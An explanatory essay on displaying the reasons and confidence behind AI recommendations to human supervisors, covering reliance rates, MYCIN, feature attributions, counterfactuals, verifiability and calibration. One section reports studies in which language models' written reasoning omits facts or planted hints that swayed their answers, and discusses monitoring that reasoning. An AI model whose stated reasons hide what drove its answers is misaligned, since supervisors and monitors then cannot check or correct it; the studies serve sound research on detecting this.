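# Showing Human Supervisors the Reasons and Confidence Behind AI Recommendations

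## What a supervisor has to decide about a recommendation

A decision-support system is a computer program that proposes an action, an option or a diagnosis to a person who remains responsible for the result. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces, control rooms and cybersecurity centres use such systems. The person can accept the proposal, change it or reject it, often within minutes or seconds. Since the 1970s, designers have supplemented the proposal with the reasons behind it and an estimate of how likely it is to be right. They have had several motives, including helping the person catch a wrong proposal.

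Suppose an operator has to send an uncrewed vehicle to a search area on the coast and can choose between a land vehicle and an aircraft. Each has a travel time, a fuel consumption and a figure for how easily outsiders could spot it. Rain and other conditions along the route change these figures. A panel shows how much each factor counts in this mission, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. A program called the Recommender uses the figures and their weights to propose one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. The operator has 25 seconds to choose, and failing to choose in time counts as a wrong decision.

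Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. Their Recommender proposed the wrong vehicle in a quarter of the missions because it had left out a condition on the route or miscalculated its effect. The students knew that it made mistakes, and they had to judge in each mission whether Plan A was wrong.

Plan A is a recommendation, meaning an option that the system proposes and a person may turn down. The operator here is also the supervisor, the person who answers for the outcome and has the authority to override the system. A rationale is whatever the screen shows as the reason for the recommendation. In the vehicle task, it can be a set of bar charts showing the scores the Recommender calculated, with symbols above each bar for the conditions it took into account. If there is rain on the route but no rain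 symbol above the bar, the operator has found a mistake. The recommendation may still be right, since in one in ten of the missions where Plan A was right, the Recommender had made a mistake of this sort that did not change the answer.

Confidence is the system's stated estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. The Recommender could report "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the students had learned to read as 90% and 60%. Calibration is how closely such figures match how often the system is actually right. Reliance means acting on the recommendation, whether or not one trusts the system. An operator who distrusts the Recommender but presses Plan A because two seconds are left has relied on it.

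Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, according to a survey of 100 articles on user studies by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*. "Reliance" also has a second meaning. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses it to describe an operator who consults few sources besides the machine, and uses "compliance" for following the machine's advice.

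### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either correct or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it. The usual names for the four combinations come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Here, a correct recommendation is treated as the signal.

| | The supervisor accepts | The supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Hit | Miss (underreliance, or "disuse") |
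| **The recommendation is wrong** | False alarm (overreliance, or "misuse") | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the supervisor accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects. Overreliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. A supervisor who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, so a high hit rate alone is no evidence of good judgement.

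Chen and colleagues list a fifth case, in which the operator notices that the system is wrong and overrides it, but makes a wrong choice of her own. For example, a physician who rejects a mistaken diagnosis may replace it with another mistaken one. This cannot happen when there are only two options and one of them is right. In other tasks, the supervisor has to choose a correct alternative as well as reject the wrong recommendation.

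### One hundred recommendations

An invented example shows why it matters to keep the rates separate. An AI system makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 75 are right. At first, the supervisor sees only the recommendation. Later, the designers add a rationale.

| | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 75 | 70 | 72 |
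| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 80 | 77 |
| Times she agreed with the AI, of 100 | 85 | 92 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 96% |
| Correct rejection rate | 40% | 20% |

She agrees with the AI more often but makes worse decisions. A company that surveyed her might well find that she likes the new display. Accepting every recommendation would yield 75 right decisions in a hundred. She still improves on that, but only by two decisions, down from five.

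The arithmetic is general. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *H* the hit rate and *C* the correct rejection rate, then in a two-option task

share of right decisions = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

With *p* at 0.75, the slightly higher hit rate adds two right decisions, and the halved correct rejection rate removes five. The net effect depends heavily on *p*. If the AI were right 95 times in 100 and both rates stayed as in the table, the supervisor would make about 91 right decisions without the rationale and 92 with it. The break-even point is about 88%. Above that, the rationale increases the total number of right decisions even though she catches half as many errors. At 95%, she would make still more right decisions by accepting every recommendation, so for a very accurate system the total is a poor guide to whether the person works as a check on it.

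Per hundred recommendations, showing the supervisor the rationale prevents two needless rejections but leads her to accept five more errors. It is therefore worth showing only where a needless rejection does more than two and a half times as much harm as an accepted error. That may be true in some tasks, such as those where a rejection delays urgent treatment, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it is.

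Signal detection theory also separates two changes that these numbers mix together. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the supervisor tells right recommendations from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, measures her leaning, with negative values for a leaning towards agreement. If *F* is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, then

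*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In the example, *d′* falls from about 1.25 to 0.91 and *c* moves from −0.88 to −1.30. The rationale has made the supervisor more inclined to agree and less able to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A display can also make people more inclined to agree while raising *d′*, and most of the gain may then come from hits, with few additional errors caught.

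### MYCIN and the question "why"

The first well-known system to give its reasons on request was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections. It used several hundred if–then rules supplied by experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

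*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists what is already established, including a negative Gram stain and a rod shape, and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to the goal of identifying the organism, and HOW moves down it. When the user asks where the Gram stain result came from, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

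The .8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that gives the strength of a conclusion, assuming the rule's conditions definitely hold. It applies to a single step of inference, although it looks like a modern confidence figure, and nobody calculated it from how often MYCIN's final advice was right.

MYCIN kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, with a note of which rules failed and why, and it answered questions from that record. This helped supervisors, because a physician who disagreed could trace the reasoning back to the fact or rule she disputed. However, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that Davis himself had pointed out that MYCIN held no justifications for its rules. It could show that it had used a rule about hospital infections, but it could not help her judge whether the rule was sound.

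The project's members gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Their survey of 200 physicians had found good explanations to be the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. They argued that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, so they must understand why it is appropriate and must sometimes be persuaded that it is. Understanding and persuasion are compatible in this argument because it concerns good advice. They conflict when the advice is wrong, because the program is then persuading physicians to accept advice that understanding should lead them to reject.

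### Selling a film or judging it

Consumer recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, made that difference clear. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed users of a film-rating site different explanations for a suggested film and asked how likely they would be to see it. One of the most convincing was a simple bar chart of the ratings given by people with similar tastes. The question measured users' willingness to follow the suggestion, but not whether they then enjoyed the film.

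Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, objected to this. They distinguished promotion, where an explanation persuades the user to choose an item, from satisfaction, where it helps her estimate how good the item will be for her. In their test, a user rated a book from the explanation alone and again after looking at the book itself. The smaller the gap between the two ratings, the better the explanation. The chart of similar users' ratings led people to overestimate the books. Bilgic and Mooney thought that accurate estimates would also serve the seller better in the long run, because they build trust.

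Judged by promotion, the invented supervisor's new rationale succeeds, since agreement has risen from 85 to 92, but it fails if judged by whether it helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones. The comparison with films has limits, because a film is a matter of taste and a bad one wastes an evening, whereas a vehicle or a diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what the supervisor likes. But the confusion between the two yardsticks has carried over, and studies still often record how people feel about an explanation. For example, *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (Ahmad, Hellgren and Said, 2025) compared purely positive film explanations with ones that also listed drawbacks, and asked 129 participants about perceived trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction. Answers to such questions cannot fill in the four cells of the table above.

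### Three levels of transparency

Operators of robots and other autonomous machines were having trouble understanding what the machines were doing and why. In military research, Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an interface should show these operators. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Human-factors researchers use the general term "automation transparency" for showing operators this kind of information about an automated system.

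Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes, such as a planned route drawn as a dashed line on a map. Level 2 adds the machine's reasoning and the constraints it has considered. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity varies with how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance why the system did not choose the nearest vehicle. Level 3 adds the projected outcome, including the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of the projection.

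Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence figures separately from level 3, despite some real overlap, because a confidence figure expresses the statistical uncertainty of the advice and does not show how the system works. The distinction is useful in practice because a designer can show either a percentage or a rationale without the other, and the two may affect a supervisor differently.

Chen and colleagues did not intend every display to include all the levels. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected result, without the reasoning. They expected more information to mean more work for the operator, though the system could do some of the calculation. They also said explicitly that transparency should not be expected to raise trust. A display that reveals a machine to be unreliable should lower trust in it. The aim is for operators to accept correct recommendations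 and reject incorrect ones at high rates.

That aim was easy to lose sight of. A year later Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model on a simulated ground vehicle, and one of their hypotheses was that more transparency would increase trust. The 45 participants, all students, saw either the vehicle's status, its status and reasoning, or both plus projections and uncertainty. Their answers to questions about the situation did not differ significantly between the groups, and on one of the trust surveys, trust rose only in the group shown status and reasoning. The groups were small, and the participants monitored the vehicle but had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the result is weak evidence either way. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a team led by the model's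 own first author (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) later reviewed a wider set of projects, including one with an agent that recommended plans, and judged the model an effective tool for calibrating trust.

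## The forms a rationale can take and what each can reveal

In their transparency model, Chen and colleagues ask designers to show a machine's reasoning but leave the form open. The choice of form depends partly on what the supervisor wants to know. Zhang and colleagues describe a classification of explanations by the question the user asks, such as "why", "why not", "what if" or "how to". If the supervisor has to catch mistakes, the choice also depends on which kinds of mistake each form would let her notice.

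### Feature contributions and heat maps

A feature is a single input to a model, such as a patient's temperature. A feature-contribution display, usually a bar chart, lists the features behind a recommendation, with a number for how much each one raised or lowered the model's output.

The best-known way to calculate these numbers is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies it to models. Suppose a hospital program uses two facts, a fever and low blood pressure, to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate overnight. SHAP runs the program with and without each fact, replacing any omitted fact with values from other patients' records and averaging the results.

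| Facts about this patient in the calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

If the fever enters the calculation first, it adds 10 points. If it enters after the blood pressure, it adds 30. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

fever = ½[(20 − 10) + (60 − 30)] = 20 points

blood pressure = ½[(30 − 10) + (60 − 20)] = 30 points

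Together they add up to 50 percentage points, the difference between the 10% baseline and this patient's 60%. Ten features can enter in more than 3.6 million orders, so in practice the software estimates the average over all orders or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is usually linear, and Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that its coefficients are then slopes. To compare a coefficient with a Shapley value, they multiply it by the difference between this patient's value for that feature and the average patient's.

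Such a display can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a bed number, or a faulty reading if the value appears next to its bar. But it doesn't show how features combine. The program above would display +20 for the fever and +30 for the blood pressure, and so would a different program in which a fever always added 20 points and low blood pressure always added 30. If a nurse discovers that the thermometer was broken and the patient has no fever, a physician who subtracts the fever's bar will expect a risk of 40%, but the program in the table would give 30%.

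The bars also leave out any fact the model never received. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

A heat map, or saliency map, applies the same idea to pictures. The software typically calculates how sensitive the score for a diagnosis is to each pixel and colours the most influential areas on the scan. The supervisor can see where in the image the evidence lay, which can expose a model that has learned from the wrong part of the picture. Rudin cites a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and not anything about the patient's body. A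 heat map would reveal this if its brightest spot were on the lettering.

A heat map shows only location. Rudin reproduces two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost identical because such maps tend to follow the edges in a picture. A radiologist who sees a highlighted nodule therefore cannot tell whether the model has treated it as a tumour or as a scar. She also cannot assume that a model is sound because its map looks sensible. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

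### Past cases and rules

Physicians and lawyers often check a decision by comparing it with earlier ones, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites this as a reason to explain by example. The classic method is *k*-nearest neighbours. In a medical setting, the program calculates the distance between the new patient's record and every stored record, finds the few patients whose records are closest, and recommends whatever most of them turned out to need. The screen shows those patients and their outcomes, so a physician can see what happened in similar cases.

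When a system shows similar past cases to support a recommendation, a physician may notice that all five of the closest patients were forty years older than hers, or that none was pregnant. Similar cases are therefore a good way to expose a recommendation that lies outside the system's experience. They don't show how the program measured similarity or whether the stored diagnoses were right, so five patients with the same mistaken diagnosis look like a strong precedent. A designer can also attach similar cases to a neural network's recommendation, but those cases may have played no part in producing it.

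Rules are the oldest form, as MYCIN illustrates. Modern programs learn them from data. Rudin prints a complete model for predicting arrest within two years of release, which an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Florida. In paraphrase:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, for anyone with more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
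4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in principle, but Rudin reports that it took under a minute on these records.

The screen can show the rule that applied, so the supervisor sees the general policy the system is applying to the case. A judge with this list can see that a 20-year-old man with no record counts as a future offender and that the prediction reverses on his 21st birthday. She may well decide that this is no basis for keeping someone in jail. As with MYCIN, the rule comes without a justification. This list also gives the same answer for four prior offences as for forty. A scoring system, which adds and subtracts points, makes finer distinctions. In Rudin's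 example, being aged 18 to 24 at release adds one point and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

### Comparisons and counterfactuals

The forms so far concern one recommendation. A supervisor choosing between two vehicles may find it more useful to see both scored against the mission's goals. In the following invented version of the vehicle task, scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

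| Goal | Weight | Land vehicle | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short travel time | 80% | 60 | 80 |
| Low fuel consumption | 10% | 90 | 40 |
| Hard to spot | 10% | 90 | 40 |
| Weighted score | | 66 | 72 |

The program multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and recommends the aircraft. The display shows why the program chose the aircraft over the land vehicle. If the operator knows of heavy rain that the program left out and thinks it should reduce the aircraft's time score from 80 to 70, she can work out that the aircraft's total falls to 64 and the land vehicle wins. She can also notice if the weights do not match her mission. A comparison can thus reveal missing conditions, wrong scores and wrong priorities, but not a third vehicle that the program never considered or a goal that nobody entered, such as the safety of the crew who have to recover the vehicle.

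Some researchers would leave out the recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an "evaluative" system that presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. This requires the person to stay active, but each decision takes more time and effort.

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different recommendation. The program finds it by searching through altered versions of the case. In the vehicle example, the program would have recommended the land vehicle if the aircraft's time score had been below 72.5. The screen needs to show only that sentence. An operator who knows that such scores are often off by ten points can see that this recommendation is fragile. A counterfactual can also expose an improper influence, for example if changing only a patient's sex changes the recommended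 treatment.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. It leaves out every other change that would have had the same effect, and the program's definition of "smallest" determines which one appears. A bank that tells an applicant she needed $1,000 less debt could perhaps also have told her she needed a longer employment history. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that the explanation doesn't help anyone weigh a fact the model lacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on the clinical evaluation of language models, warns that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification.

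Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four of these forms in one task. Each of the 288 participants decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with a recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and past examples, feature contributions, rules or counterfactuals. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable but were more accurate overall with them. Feature contributions did not improve overall accuracy. Counterfactuals increased reliance and reduced mental effort when the AI was right, but this does not show whether they helped anyone catch a wrong recommendation.

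### Source links and free text

A system can also show where a claim came from. It searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, bases its answer on them, and displays or links to them next to the answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, a program asked where Albert Einstein was born answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article that says so. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In a hospital, the passage might be a paragraph of a treatment guideline or a line in the patient's own record.

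Source links let supervisors catch invented facts and misreadings, such as a guideline's adult dose recommended for a child. They do not show what the search missed. If a later guideline withdrew the advice but the search did not find it, the supervisor will see only the older guideline, which still matches the recommendation.

Finally, a language model can write its reasons in ordinary prose. It produces the text one fragment at a time, choosing each based on what is likely to follow the words so far. Many current systems are "reasoning models", which write a long working text, often called thinking tokens, before the answer that the user normally sees. The model can answer almost any question in prose, including a follow-up. The text can reveal a misread test result or a step that doesn't follow, if the mistake appears in it. If the text omits something that influenced the answer, nothing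 on the screen shows that it is missing.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the recommendation. The CORELS list is completely faithful, because the four lines on the screen are the model. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. SHAP, LIME and heat maps explain such a model afterwards, and researchers call the results post-hoc explanations.

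Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations should not be used for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person relying on it does not know which ones.

Two models can also produce similar outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS and used race as a factor, and it concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. It may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could produce similar predictions.

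The alternative is to use a model that people can read. Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data (tables of meaningful features). The three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries for each person. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and make larger improvements. A simpler model also gives a supervisor fewer entries to check. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, and nobody can check all 130 during a bail hearing.

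Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, predicts that the ban would nearly end the use of black boxes for such decisions.

Comparisons of accuracy on tables of data largely support Rudin's view. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. The policy study also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets,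 reports that those that aim for the smallest possible model take significantly longer to train.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images and sound than for tables. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts Rudin's case for using them on tables but doubts that they can match neural networks on images. It also says that an organisation with an older or inaccessible system can only add explanations afterwards. Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but a hospital that has already bought a scanner with a black-box model cannot redesign it.

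Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on different grounds. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. In their view, a physician mainly needs a functional understanding of the system, meaning the ability to predict how its output would change if the patient were different. They cite a study by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations improved this ability.

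The comparison with human experts is the weaker part of this defence, since experts' reasons can also mislead, and colleagues can at least question one another. Functional understanding is a better standard, partly because it can be measured. Selbæk and Hammer measure it without human subjects. They turn each explanation into a small predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the features, fitting only the overall level, and then check how well the predictor reproduces the black box's output on new cases. Across 13 real datasets, the best method depended on how strongly the features were correlated, and SHAP did best on real data with correlated features. Some widely used quality measures scored a deliberately damaged explanation higher than the intact one. A hospital could conclude from a good average on such a test that an explanation method is broadly sound for its model. Rudin's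 objection about the individual case would still stand, because the physician cannot tell whether the bars for a particular patient are among the inaccurate ones.

### Testing what a language model leaves out

A language model's written reasons are an output, like its answer, and may omit things that influenced that answer. They can look like a direct record of how the model reached the answer because the same system produces both. Researchers test for omissions by changing something in the question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the written reasons mention what they changed.

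*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model's explanations cite the facts that influence its answers, using 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients. A second language model removed one fact at a time from each question. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version, estimated how much each removal changed the answers, and recorded how often the explanations gave that fact as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between a fact's influence and how often the explanations cite it, so a score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30.

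One question described a 19-year-old with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing treatment. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less influence. A physician checking those explanations would have examined the wrong facts. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The scores are imprecise because there were only 30 questions (the range for Claude's score is 0.01 to 0.59).

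Most tests of newer models plant a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, adding misleading hints of six kinds. One kind attributed an answer to a professor, and another presented it as unauthorised information. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

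In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young separated the working text from the visible answer. The 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint divide as follows.

| Where the response mentions the hint | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Working text and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

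A user who sees only the final answer would therefore see no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its working text in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned the hint.

These figures are rough. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", which can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. A model may also have reached some of the wrong answers without being influenced by the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method itself, arguing from experiments with small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

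*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also concealed biases and illogical shortcuts on ordinary questions without planted hints, although reasoning models generally did better than others. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), pairs of reasoning texts that reached opposite answers to the same question were 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A supervisor would find few signs in such a text that the answer is wrong, since much the same text could have preceded the opposite answer.

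This matters to developers because they hope to detect misbehaviour by monitoring the working text. Young summarises a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that working text can be informative enough for monitoring without being a perfect record. The table is consistent with that, since 87.8% of the working texts mentioned the hint somewhere. Monitoring software can search every working text in full for warning signs, whereas a supervisor with a minute to decide will probably read only the visible answer.

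### Checking a recommendation without solving the task

A faithful rationale can still be of little use. If a model recommends the wrong treatment because it gives too much weight to a real symptom, a faithful rationale will cite that symptom, and the supervisor may find it convincing. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is the wrong goal when someone has to decide on a single case. In their view, a rationale improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and verifying must take less effort than solving the task from scratch.

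Suppose that solving a task takes *s* seconds, checking the recommendation takes *v* seconds, and the recommendation is right with probability *p*. A person who checks every recommendation, and solves the task only when the check fails, spends on average

*v* + (1 − *p*)*s* seconds.

Checking saves time on average whenever *v*, the time a check takes, is less than *ps*, where *p* is the probability that the system is right and *s* is the time the task takes without it. If the task takes 60 seconds and the system is right 75% of the time, the check must take less than 45 seconds to save time. A ten-second check reduces the average total to 25 seconds.

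Fok and Weld use a maze as an example of a task that is easy to check. The question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can confirm the answer by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. This check works whether the AI used that path to find its answer or drew it afterwards.

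Even an AI that is usually wrong helps someone who can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy, assisted by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose correct answers she can always recognise. She accepts those answers and classifies the remaining images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

In the maze, a line that runs through a wall shows that the rationale is wrong, but a valid path may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to the recommended exit does little to show that it is the closest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, though the person would still have to trust that each path is the shortest.

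Suppose an AI reads a CT scan of the lungs, recommends a diagnosis of cancer, and displays a heat map. If the bright area is outside the lung, the radiologist learns that something is wrong with the AI's reasoning. But the patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to read the scan from the beginning. If the bright area covers a nodule, she still has to judge whether the nodule is malignant. And if the AI finds no cancer, the map cannot show her a nodule that the AI missed.

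Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, already knowing the experiments' results.

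Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues that seems to count against the argument. Radiologists in the study identified lung lesions in chest X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. This result may still fit Fok and Weld's view, since they treat verifiability as a matter of degree. Finding a lesion partly involves searching the image, and a map that points to the right place shortens the search. A heat map helps much less with a judgement such as whether a patient will develop sepsis overnight, which depends on many findings at once, including some that neither the physician nor the model can observe.

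## Where a confidence figure comes from and when it is wrong

A physician whose screen shows nothing she can check a sepsis forecast against may still want to know how often such forecasts are right. She can learn this from a confidence figure only if someone has compared the system's past figures with what happened to the patients. The usual methods of producing these figures do not include this comparison, so developers have to make it afterwards.

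### Four ways to produce a percentage

Many classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, calculate a raw score for each option. A formula called softmax turns the scores into class probabilities. If *zₖ* is the score of option *k*, its probability is

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*).

Suppose a program gives pneumonia a score of 4, heart failure 2 and a blood clot in the lung 1. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the screen shows pneumonia at 84%. The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the patient has, so a patient with a fourth disease can still get a high figure for one of these three. Training also tends to push the top figure too high, because a network can keep improving its results on cases it has already seen by raising the score of the right answer.

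For multiple-choice questions, designers can get a confidence figure from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next fragments of text. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, took the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They point out that this method fails when the model reasons in writing first. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is very likely to come next, whether or not C is right.

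An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, for instance from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities, and the spread between those probabilities indicates how much the answer depends on chance differences in training.

Repeated sampling estimates confidence by asking a single language model the same question many times and measuring how often its answers agree. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If 14 of 20 responses recommend the same antibiotic, the system reports 70%. Before counting, the software has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Twenty responses take about 20 times as much computing as one. A model that has learned a false fact may also repeat it in every response, which gives a wrong answer a high confidence figure.

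An easier method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the supplier withholds the model's internal probabilities, as many do. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that the reply is just more generated text. A model can learn from its training text how people express certainty without learning how often its own answers are right.

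### Chance and missing knowledge

Five networks in an ensemble estimate the probability of sepsis for two invented patients.

| | Estimates of the five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| Patient B | 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% | 50% |

The screen would show 50% for both. If *pᵢ* is the estimate of network *i* and *p̄* the average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

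*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*.

The total is 0.25 for each patient. Disagreement between the networks contributes nothing for patient A but 0.145 for patient B, more than half of the total. Researchers call uncertainty in the situation itself "aleatoric" and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge "epistemic".

Rereading patient A's record is unlikely to help, but the physician can order another test, watch the patient more closely, or choose a treatment that does little harm if sepsis never develops. The networks probably disagree about patient B because few patients in the training records resembled this one. The physician should give the 50% little weight and rely on her own examination, or ask a colleague who has treated such patients.

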